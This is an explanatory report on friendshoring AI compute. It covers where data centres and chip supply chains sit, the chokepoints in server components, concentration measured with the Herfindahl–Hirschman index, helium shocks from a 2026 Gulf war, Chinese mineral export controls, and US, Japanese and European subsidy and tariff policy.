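# Friendshoring AI compute: placing data centres and chip supply chains in allied countries

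## What friendshoring is and what AI compute consists of

Friendshoring means moving production or infrastructure to countries that a government considers allies or trusted partners. In artificial intelligence, the term covers both locating the data centres where companies train and run their models and making the chips inside them. Most of the documented policy is American. It grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which showed rich countries how much they depended on unreliable suppliers.

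Older terms for moving production are based on geography. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Geopolitics and the De-Risking Supply Chains* defines offshoring as moving activities to other continents, nearshoring as moving them to a neighbouring country, and reshoring as bringing them back. Onshoring is similar to reshoring but also covers building at home in the first place. Companies often nearshore for commercial reasons, such as the lower import tariffs and cheaper shipping listed by the World Economic Forum (2023). Those savings matter little for a data centre because its output travels by cable.

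Friendshoring selects countries by their politics, so it can overlap with related strategies. An American company's factory in Mexico, for example, can be both nearshoring and friendshoring. It is harder to settle which countries count as friends, and in practice this depends on which ones the government decides to trust. Port Economics, Management and Policy's definition requires similar norms and values or a similar political system. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, would struggle to meet that definition as a friend of the United States, yet in May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centres there and in Saudi Arabia, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

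### Where the term came from

The term "ally-shoring" came before "friendshoring". Elaine Dezenski of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and John Austin of the Michigan Economic Center proposed it in a July 2020 Newsweek article, *Re-Forge Strategic Alliances and Check China Abroad, Rebuild Economy at Home*. They credited Bonnie Glick, then deputy head of the American aid agency USAID, with saying "allied-shoring" in private. The pandemic had prompted calls to bring supply chains home, but Dezenski and Austin wanted to bring back only strategic goods and buy the rest from democratically minded allies. Their list of partners included Vietnam, a one-party state, so "ally" was loosely defined from the start.

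Brookings' *Rebuilding America's economy and foreign policy with 'ally-shoring'* made the economic case for ally-shoring in June 2021. It argued that cars and phones combine dozens of parts from around the world, and that nobody could afford one made only from domestic parts. It added that a push to onshore would annoy allies and reduce US influence. That same month, the Biden administration published reviews of four critical supply chains. In *The White House Announces Key Findings from 100-Day Reviews* (2021), the law firm Baker McKenzie described them as focusing on "onshoring, nearshoring, or even 'friend-shoring'".

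Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, made the term widely known in a speech at the Atlantic Council on 13 April 2022, seven weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. In the published text, *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen on Way Forward*, she calls for "free but secure trade" and for friend-shoring supply chains to "a large number of trusted countries". She worried that a country with a strong market position in a raw material, technology or product could use that position to disrupt the American economy or extract political concessions.

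Yellen's colleagues meant something narrower by friendshoring. *What do the Friends of Friend-shoring Think Its Rationale Is?* (Harput, 2022) compared the administration's statements and found that Yellen spoke of adding trading partners, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo put domestic production first and looked to allies for what America could not make. Raimondo rejected friendshoring for semiconductors, saying "we need to move to making chips in America, not friend-shoring." This disagreement matters for AI compute because chips are its most expensive part.

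### What an AI data centre contains

AI compute means the chips, servers and data centres used to train and run AI models. The research group Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings, close together, that share a hardware owner or operator and contain hardware specialised for AI. The buildings hold racks of servers, each containing several AI chips, memory and the network links that let thousands of chips work on one problem. The chips may be Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or ones that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The site also has transformers, batteries, cooling equipment and sometimes its own generators. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the computing equipment accounts for the large majority of the capital cost, and its price is similar worldwide. A site may also store model weights, the numbers that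 make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model.

The industry measures a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (millions of watts). A count of chips would be misleading because a new chip may do the work of several old ones. Developers also have to secure power before any chip can run, and outsiders can estimate it. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI explains that it multiplies the number of chips by the power each chip's server draws. Where it does not know the number of chips, it infers the power from cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

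Data centre capacity is usually given as IT power, the power capacity that the computing hardware needs. The whole site needs more, mainly for cooling. To estimate the site's total, Epoch AI by default multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Google and Amazon) and by 1.4 for everyone else. Both IT power and the site total are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

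To measure how much calculation a site can do, which megawatts do not show, analysts convert its chips into "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing each chip's peak operations per second, on 8-bit numbers, by the H100's. The unit is rough because a peak rate leaves out how fast memory feeds the chip and how well many chips work together.

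The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 946 MW of IT power. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site's capital cost at $35.8 billion and its computing capacity at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The first cluster had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, which Epoch AI rates at 278,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly two and a half H100s each. Land clearing began in February 2025, the first cluster was running by October, and the site reached 946 MW in June 2026. SpaceXAI owns the site and installed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi to get power quickly. Two other AI companies, Anthropic and Cursor, also use the chips.

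Such rankings change fast. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, at 1,037 MW. In an undated Epoch AI overview, probably later, Colossus 2 is ahead again at 1,246 MW. These gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 946 MW, that range is about 680 to 1,320 MW.

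Data centres do two main kinds of AI work. Training builds a model by adjusting its weights over a vast amount of data, and the most advanced models require a massive cluster of chips. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Inference benefits from a site near users, who notice slow replies, while training can happen almost anywhere with enough power. The two are hard to separate in practice, because developers also run models in large numbers for their own research, and one site can do all of this in parallel.

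How the world's compute is split between training and inference is uncertain. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency, which sees a decisive shift in energy use towards inference, but also cites an August 2025 report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear. The split matters a good deal to a government choosing what to place abroad, because companies have a commercial reason to run inference near foreign users but mostly have no such reason for training.

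### Where the compute is

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States' share of global AI supercomputer performance at around 75% in March 2025 and China's at around 15%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the same American figure for 2025 and less than 5% for the European Union. They found no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea, which are all American allies.

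Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This doesn't show that China's share fell from the 15% reported in 2025, because the methods differ. The 2025 figure is a total for the supercomputers that researchers could identify, and its Chinese share is unreliable. The same dataset puts China at about 40% in early 2022, a peak that may only reflect sparse data. The 2026 figure is based on tracking chips through customs records and domestic production data.

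Smuggling makes customs records less reliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

A country's measured share of AI compute can depend as much on the unit as on the data. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China at 11.5% of world compute in gigawatts but about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. It puts Europe at roughly 5%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this measure counts a small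 server hall the same as a site as large as Colossus 2.

None of these figures shows who controls the machines. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including machines outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share by value was 56%. These percentages are rough, because the data end in 2024 and more than half the projects had no identifiable operator. Companies also use chips they don't own. Most of the leading AI developers rent their chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and a Chinese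 company can rent chips in another country without any of them being counted in China's total.

### What governments want from it

The first aim of friendshoring is to maintain supply during a crisis. *That's What (Economic) Friends Are For* (2025) summarises the original American objectives as depending less on China and responding better to supply shocks. This aim continued after the Biden administration. After China began to require export licences for rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need, the Trump White House's *Strengthening America's Industrial Supply Chains* (2026) described working with allies and widening sourcing at home and abroad to avoid depending on any one source.

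Some economists doubt that friendshoring needs a policy. Harput cites the trade economist Gene Grossman, who observes that firms already have reasons to avoid disruption. Grossman and two co-authors add that the best policy depends on facts governments can rarely observe, and that companies may spend too much on resilience. Harput complains that advocates never named the market failure they meant to fix. That is a fair objection to subsidising a spare supplier, but a weaker one to the more political aims, since no company earns anything by keeping compute from a rival state.

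One of those is influence over how AI is used. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host the data centres will shape who controls AI and what values it contains, and they want democracies to host most of them. Findings by Richardson and colleagues complicate this, because a government can claim legal authority over a data centre either because it is on its territory or because one of its companies runs it. When an American firm operates a site in India, both governments have a claim. The US government gains some control over chips that have already left the country, and the host government has less control than the site's location suggests. India's data centre policy and the European Commission's AI plan both present domestic data centres as a matter of sovereignty, but sites run by foreign operators may not provide it. Europe 2031 nevertheless argues that foreign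 companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute.

Governments also want a share of the income. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that companies and states will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres worldwide in 2026. Dezenski and Austin promised factory jobs in the American Midwest, but data centres employ few people once they are running. Brookings lists limited job creation among the reasons some American communities oppose them. A host's gains therefore have to come mostly from taxes, investment returns and its own companies' use of the compute. The Gulf states have used sovereign wealth to buy stakes in AI infrastructure.

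The last aim is to deny all this to rivals, above all China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say openly that they want to shift relative progress, not speed up the overall buildout. Chip factories already run close to their limit, according to Europe 2031, so more chips for one country mean fewer for others. But in Europe 2031's more ambitious scenario, Europe triples its share of compute to 15% by 2031, and about nine of the ten percentage points it gains come from the United States. Only about one and a half come from China, which is building a separate supply. These figures are scenario assumptions, but they point to a real conflict between the United States and allies that want a larger share of compute, because for now that share would come mainly from America's.

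### Main events, 2022 to November 2026

- **April 2022:** Yellen calls for friend-shoring in her Atlantic Council speech.
- **October 2022:** the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **January 2025:** the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts the world into tiers for access to AI chips.
- **May 2025:** Trump announces the data centre agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.
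- **December 2025:** the United States and partner countries launch Pax Silica, a group that cooperates on AI supply chains.
- **March 2026:** Iranian drones damage three Amazon data centres in the Middle East.
- **November 2026:** the United States rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced.

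## Tracing what an AI server depends on, country by country

Nvidia's current flagship AI server is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of processors that works as a single computer. Nvidia lists its main parts as 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera central processors (CPUs) and 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside each GPU. A 100 MW data centre takes about 40,000 of the GPUs, or roughly 556 racks. Each rack contains 1.3 million components, according to Domino Theory's *World's Best Supply Chain Jensen Huang Praises Taiwan at Nvidia GTC Keynote*.

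Nvidia makes almost none of these parts. It designs the chips and pays other companies to manufacture, package and test them. In its February 2026 annual report, Nvidia described its supply chain as mainly concentrated in Asia, with some expansion into the United States and Latin America. A government that wants to friendshore the server therefore has to look beyond Nvidia for chokepoints, which are steps with so few suppliers that losing one supplier stops the rest of production.

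### Minerals, gases, wafers and chemicals

Chips are made from quartz, which refiners turn into very pure silicon. Wafer makers melt the silicon, pull it into a single crystal and slice the crystal into thin discs called wafers. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, sell about half of the world's wafers, and companies in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea sell most of the rest. The pots used to melt the silicon are made from unusually pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Supplies from within the United States can also fail, as they did when Hurricane Helene stopped those mines for some weeks in 2024.

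Chip factories, known as fabs, also use hundreds of chemicals. One of the hardest to replace is photoresist, a light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern of the circuit. Japanese companies make roughly 90% of the grades that the most advanced chips need.

The minerals whose supply China dominates matter less for the processor than for the equipment around it. Gallium goes into power-conversion chips and lasers, germanium into optical fibre, and rare earths into the magnets of fans, pumps and chipmaking machines. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium and refines around 90% of its rare earths. The world uses less than a thousand tonnes of gallium a year, so a stockpile would be cheap. Other countries could also extract gallium at their alumina refineries, but low Chinese prices have given them little reason to do so.

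Fabs use helium, which comes mostly from natural gas plants, to carry heat away from wafers. The United States is the largest producer, and Qatar and Russia are the other main ones, according to St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*. Qatar normally supplies about 30% of the world's helium.

### Design software, lithography and logic fabrication

Nvidia's engineers design their chips with specialised software, and three companies sell most of it. Synopsys and Cadence are American, while Siemens EDA has a German owner but does much of its work in the United States. The United States is the only country that doesn't depend on another for this software. China experienced the effects of that dependence in May 2025, when the United States began to require licences for sales to Chinese customers. It dropped the requirement that July.

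The design then goes to a fab, where a lithography machine projects it onto a wafer coated with photoresist. Workers and robots etch away material and add new material, repeating the process for dozens of layers over several months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines. It buys their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and builds the light source in San Diego. The American-made light source helps the US government claim some control over where the machines go. ASML and its partners needed about two decades to turn EUV into a production tool.

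Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the Rubin GPU. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned 70.4% of all foundry revenue (revenue from making chips to other companies' designs) and Samsung came second with 7.1%, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). TrendForce, a market research firm, put TSMC's share at 72% in the first quarter of 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global semiconductor foundry market share*, which covers a slightly different market, puts it at 73% in the second quarter.

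These percentages understate the dependence because they include older, simpler chips for cars and household appliances. Estimates usually put Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that calculate rather than store data, at around 90%. Nvidia names Samsung as another of its foundries, but to move a design from one company's process to the other's, engineers have to redo much of the physical layout and test the result.

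### Memory, packaging and substrates

An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory dies, which are thin pieces of silicon, and running thousands of connections vertically through them. Each Rubin GPU carries 288 gigabytes of the newest version, HBM4. Only three companies make HBM in large volumes. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. Most of that revenue still came from the previous version, HBM3E, so the shares for Vera Rubin's memory may be quite different. SK hynix and Samsung are South Korean. Micron is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

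Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one working AI chip. Nvidia uses a TSMC process called CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate, which places the processor and memory side by side on a layer of silicon with very fine wiring. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan, with help from the Taiwanese packaging company SPIL. Chips made in a fab outside Taiwan still depend on Taiwan if they have to go there for packaging.

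The packaged dies sit on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects them to the rest of the server. The main makers include Unimicron and Kinsus in Taiwan and Ibiden in Japan. Nearly all of them buy the insulating film between the wiring layers from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto.

### Assembling the rack

Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and other Taiwanese companies assemble the boards and racks. Nvidia says more than a million rack components come together in Taiwan from 25 factory sites. But assembly is also the most widely spread step in the chain. When Nvidia (2026) announced in May that Vera Rubin was moving into full production, it counted 150 suppliers in Taiwan and more than 350 factories across 30 countries. Its list of system builders includes the US companies Dell, HPE and Supermicro, and the Chinese company Lenovo.

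The table shows the whole chain. Shares without a precise date are approximate. The last column gives rough estimates of how long other suppliers would need to restore most of the lost output, assuming money is available and the lost supplier doesn't help.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share of the market | In an allied country? | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium and rare-earth processing | China | About 99% of primary gallium, 90% of refined rare earths | No | 2–5 years for gallium, 5–10 for rare earths |
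| Helium | United States, Qatar, Russia | Qatar about 30% | Yes, except Russia | Months to change supplier, years to build new plants |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO (Japan) | About 50% together | Yes | 2–4 years |
| Advanced photoresist | Several Japanese companies | About 90% | Yes | 2–4 years |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (US and Germany) | At least 75% together | Yes | 5–10 years |
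| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Yes | 10 years or more |
| Logic fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72–73% of all foundry revenue, about 90% of the most advanced chips | A close partner, but without a US defence treaty | 5–10 years |
| HBM | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18% | Yes | 3–5 years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and SPIL (Taiwan) | Large majority | As for logic fabrication | 2–4 years |
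| Substrates | Unimicron and Kinsus (Taiwan), Ibiden (Japan) | Spread among several companies, but Ajinomoto (Japan) makes nearly all the film | Yes for Japan; Taiwan as above | 2–3 years, longer for the film |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron (Taiwan) | Large majority | As for logic fabrication, with factories in many countries | 1–2 years |

By this count, nearly everything already comes from the United States, its allies or Taiwan. Only the minerals depend mainly on a rival. For most of the chain, there is little production to move from rivals to friends, so the main question is how safe the existing friends are.

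### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. To calculate it, square each supplier's percentage share and add up the results. With shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The index is 100², or 10,000, when one supplier has the whole market, and close to zero when there are many tiny suppliers. If two suppliers have shares of 90% and 10%, the index is 8,100 + 100 = 8,200. With shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, it is 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400. Squaring gives the largest supplier extra weight, which suits a supply chain because losing that supplier does the most damage.

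Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. An index of 8,200 is equivalent to 1.2 suppliers and an index of 5,400 to 1.9. American competition authorities, who use the index to judge mergers, treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Every AI chip step with usable figures is far above that limit, though the limit is meant to protect buyers from high prices and does not account for war or embargoes.

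For a friendshoring policy, countries' market shares matter as much as companies'. The foundry figures that Evertiq reports for the end of 2025 give a concentration index of about 5,075 by company. Grouping the companies by home country combines TSMC with three smaller Taiwanese firms, for a total share of 76.2%, and raises the index to about 5,940. If Taiwan makes 90% of the most advanced chips and one other country makes the rest, the index for those chips is 8,200, as in the first example.

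The index can fall by company while rising by country, as it did for HBM between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. SK hynix's share fell from 64% to 50% while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%, and the index by company fell from about 4,760 to 3,910. The index by country rose from about 6,680 to 7,210 because both companies are South Korean and Micron's share shrank. Buyers had more choice between companies but slightly less protection against a crisis in Korea.

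### What the index misses

An index for one step also misses anything that its suppliers share further up the chain. Suppose a government persuaded Nvidia and other buyers to split their orders for advanced chips equally between TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. The index for that step would fall from 8,200 to 5,000, but both companies would still print those chips with ASML's machines, and the index for EUV lithography would still be 10,000. If ASML stopped supplying machines, parts and engineers, chip production at both companies would suffer. Similarly, a buyer can divide substrate orders between Taiwan and Japan and still depend on Ajinomoto's film.

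Some components made in one country need parts from another. SK hynix, a South Korean company with half of the HBM market, relies on Taiwan's TSMC to make the bottom die of its newest product, HBM4. This die controls the memory stacked above it. A map that lists HBM under South Korea and logic under Taiwan would miss this link and show the two as separate risks.

The index also doesn't account for whether a supplier is friendly or hostile. In the wider market for DRAM, the ordinary memory from which HBM is built, the index fell from about 3,110 to 2,750 in the year to mid-2026, based on Counterpoint Research's market shares. Part of the fall came from the Chinese memory maker CXMT, which grew from 4% of the market to 10%. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that China's SMIC has been closing in on Samsung in the foundry market. The index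 counts growth of this kind as diversification, even though it is little use to a government that wants to buy only from allies.

A government can correct for some of this by calculating the index at every step, not just the last one, and recalculating it after grouping suppliers that rely on the same source. It can also leave out countries it would not buy from in a crisis. These corrections don't account for how long it would take to rebuild production elsewhere, so the table needs a separate column for that. Server assembly and logic fabrication are both concentrated among Taiwanese companies, but assembly lines could be rebuilt elsewhere much faster than advanced fabs.

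### Helium and the 2026 Gulf war

During the war between Iran, Israel and the United States, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and struck Qatari gas facilities in March 2026, cutting off most of the helium from Qatar, one of these shared sources. Taiwan was badly placed because its chipmakers had bought nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Squaring the Qatari shares alone gives about 2,100 points for 2021 and 7,700 for 2025, an increase that an index of chip production would not have shown.

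Other governments then protected their own supplies. Russia restricted helium exports in April. China, which was short of helium itself, temporarily blocked exports in July, according to ABC News' *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking* (2026). Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas company, raised its helium prices by more than 30% on average in July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

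The effect on chip production seems to have been small. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) found no affordable substitute for helium, since neon might cost 10,000 times as much. But early in the war, SK hynix said that it had enough stock and a range of suppliers, and saw "almost no chance" of being affected. The American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor reported that one of its three suppliers was restricting deliveries. Sophia Hayes, a chemistry professor, had heard of no plants shutting down by November. This evidence is thin, and chipmakers have reason to reassure their customers, but a shutdown at TSMC or SK hynix would have been hard to hide.

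American gas filled much of the gap. By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were getting more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). The United States had sold its federal helium reserve just two years earlier. In October the Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal finance available to producers. The three Asian countries are now less exposed to Iranian attacks on a supplier, but they depend more on the United States, which could decide to keep its helium for domestic use.

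The war's best-documented effect on chipmaking is the disruption of helium supplies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the war also disrupted the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which made it harder to bring in materials for building data centres in the Gulf.

### Allies under threat, allies that could refuse, and a rival

The risk in Taiwan is an attack by China, which claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. A blockade would disrupt logic fabrication, packaging, substrate production and much of server assembly at the same time, and chips could not be shipped out, however good relations were between Taipei and Washington. Stockpiles would last some months. After that, the only remedy is capacity elsewhere, including the new factories that TSMC and others are building abroad. Taiwan has reason to be careful about this expansion, because many Taiwanese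 believe that the world's need for their chips gives other countries an incentive to defend them, and each advanced fab that opens overseas weakens that protection a little.

The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are safer from invasion, but their governments could refuse to supply. Allies have restricted supplies to each other before. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. Korean companies kept their fabs running, but the two governments took almost four years to settle the matter. A third country could also pressure a government into refusing. Samsung and SK hynix both own large memory plants in China, which China could target to punish South Korea for siding too closely with the United States.

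These allies face the same risk from the United States. Their fabs need American design software and machines, and their data centres need Nvidia's chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list Nvidia, ASML and TSMC as the concentrated suppliers through which policy can determine who gets compute. If any of these countries refused to supply the others, it would hurt its own companies and invite retaliation. This mutual dependence is probably a better protection than any promise, at least while each country controls a step that the others can't replace. Building a spare supplier for every step would reduce the risk from a refusal, but it would also give each country less reason to keep supplying the others.

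China has already used its hold on minerals, which differs from other suppliers' because American chip policy is aimed at China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues single out critical minerals as a part of the supply chain where the chokepoints lie outside the democracies, and they want allied governments to run a common industrial policy for these minerals. Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, is one place where those governments could do so.

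### China's mineral export controls

China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States extended its chip controls to HBM and more chipmaking equipment, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to the United States in principle, and promised stricter checks on graphite. It added licensing for certain rare earths in April 2025. That October, it greatly widened the rare-earth rules, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

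Most of the harsher measures are now on hold. After a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, China suspended both the October rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for a year from November 2025. When that year ran out it extended both suspensions, but only for about two months:

- **Rare earths:** the October 2025 rules remain suspended until 10 January 2027. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the extension also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. The April 2025 licensing rules were not part of the suspension.
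- **Gallium, germanium and antimony:** the ban on exports to the United States remains suspended until 27 January 2027. A separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users is still in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". He described the controls as a way to protect China's national security and prevent wider instability, much as American officials defend their limits on chips. The extensions also came while the two governments were negotiating a broader trade deal, and a deadline every two months keeps the minerals under negotiation.

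The suspension gives American buyers a good opportunity to build up stocks, but it makes a gallium plant or a rare-earth refinery outside China harder to finance. Such a plant takes years to build and would have to compete with cheap Chinese material whenever Beijing allows exports. Investors have little reason to fund one unless a government guarantees a price or agrees to buy the output.

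## Moving chip production to allied countries: cost and time

A chip factory in the United States, Japan or Germany costs more to build and run than one in Taiwan, and, as with gallium, few customers will pay extra in an ordinary year for a supply they would need only in a crisis. Governments make up the difference with grants and tax credits, or make imports more expensive with tariffs. They also negotiate investment pledges, often in exchange for relief from those tariffs.

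### Grants and tax credits

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, set aside $39 billion to build and modernise chip factories in the United States. It also created a tax credit worth 25% of what a company spends on a qualifying plant. Grant recipients, including Taiwanese and South Korean companies, may not substantially expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years.

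The Commerce Department awarded most of the money before Biden left office, including $7.9 billion to Intel and $6.6 billion to TSMC. The Trump administration kept the programme, but in August 2025 it converted Intel's unpaid grants into a stake of about 10% in the company. A month earlier, Congress had raised the tax credit to 35%. The credit has no overall ceiling, so for a large builder it is now worth far more than the grants. Every $10 billion of qualifying spending earns $3.5 billion, over half of TSMC's grant. The 2025 law kept the deadline set in 2022, so companies must begin construction by the end of 2026 to claim the credit.

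Japan has relied on grants. It promised up to ¥1.2 trillion (about $8 billion) for two TSMC fabs in Kumamoto and has committed more than that to Rapidus, a new Japanese company that aims to mass-produce advanced chips from 2027. The first Kumamoto fab is running. Rapidus has made working test transistors but has never produced chips in volume, so it is the riskier investment.

The European Chips Act took effect in September 2023 and aims to raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The €43 billion announced for it combines public and private money, and most of the factory subsidies come from national budgets. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2025 that Europe was very unlikely to reach the target, citing a Commission forecast of 11.7%. In July 2025, Intel cancelled a €30 billion site in Magdeburg for which Germany had offered about €10 billion. The subsidy would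 have covered a third of the cost, but Intel was short of customers as well as money.

### Tariffs and negotiated pledges

The United States imposes chip tariffs under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president charge duties after the Commerce Department investigates how imports affect national security (Council on Foreign Relations, *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*). In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow range of advanced chips. The tariff covers AI chips defined by their performance and memory bandwidth, but exempts seven uses, including data centres in the United States (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Because of that exemption, $143.2 billion of computer imports entered the country almost free of the tariff in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao 2026, *Exemption that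 shields US$143 billion of US server imports*).

The exemption may not last. The Commerce Department's review of it was due on 1 July and had not appeared by late August. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* relays a report that the administration might extend the tariff to servers and scrap the exemption. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, estimates that applying the 25% rate to data centres would cost the US economy $90 billion a year. It expects developers to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The group has a motive to estimate high, but a tariff on servers would be expensive because it would apply to the full price of each machine, including Nvidia's profit.

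The tariff is more useful to the administration as a threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has promised a broad chip tariff that would exempt companies committed to American manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The separate tariffs that Washington proposed in November 2026 over excess manufacturing capacity exclude chips because Section 232 already covers them, Ahn (2026) reports in South Korea's *Electronic Times*.

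The US–Taiwan trade agreement, announced in January 2026 and signed in February, offers relief from this threat in return for investment. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, which Lutnick said includes $100 billion that TSMC had already promised. Taiwan's government is to guarantee up to another $250 billion of credit. In return, the United States cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%. While building an American fab, a company may also import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of Section 232 duties. Once the fab is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

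Eight days after the signing, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the 15% rate applied to. The chip quotas survived because they are based on a different law. The quotas are worth little while data centres are exempt. If the broad tariff took effect, they would become valuable, and TSMC would have a strong advantage over any rival without an American fab.

### TSMC's factories in Arizona

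TSMC announced its first advanced American fab in May 2020, budgeting $12 billion and planning to start production in 2024. Construction began in April 2021. In July 2023 the company postponed production to 2025, saying that Arizona had too few workers who could install the specialised equipment, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. It started volume production in the last quarter of 2024, ahead of the revised schedule and about three and a half years after construction began.

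On its July 2026 earnings call, TSMC added another $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). On 4 December President Trump helped to break ground on the latest expansion (The White House, *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance*, 2026). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced a further $100 billion there, which could bring the total to $365 billion (Stimson, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, 2026).

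The new total is uncertain. *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026) reports that TSMC still gave the figure as $265 billion after the ceremony. *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the same number in the latest formal statements from the company and the US government. Neither total has a deadline. Asked in July when TSMC would spend the money, Wei said he had a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market and customers. A government that needs capacity by a certain year should therefore base its estimates on fabs under construction rather than on pledges.

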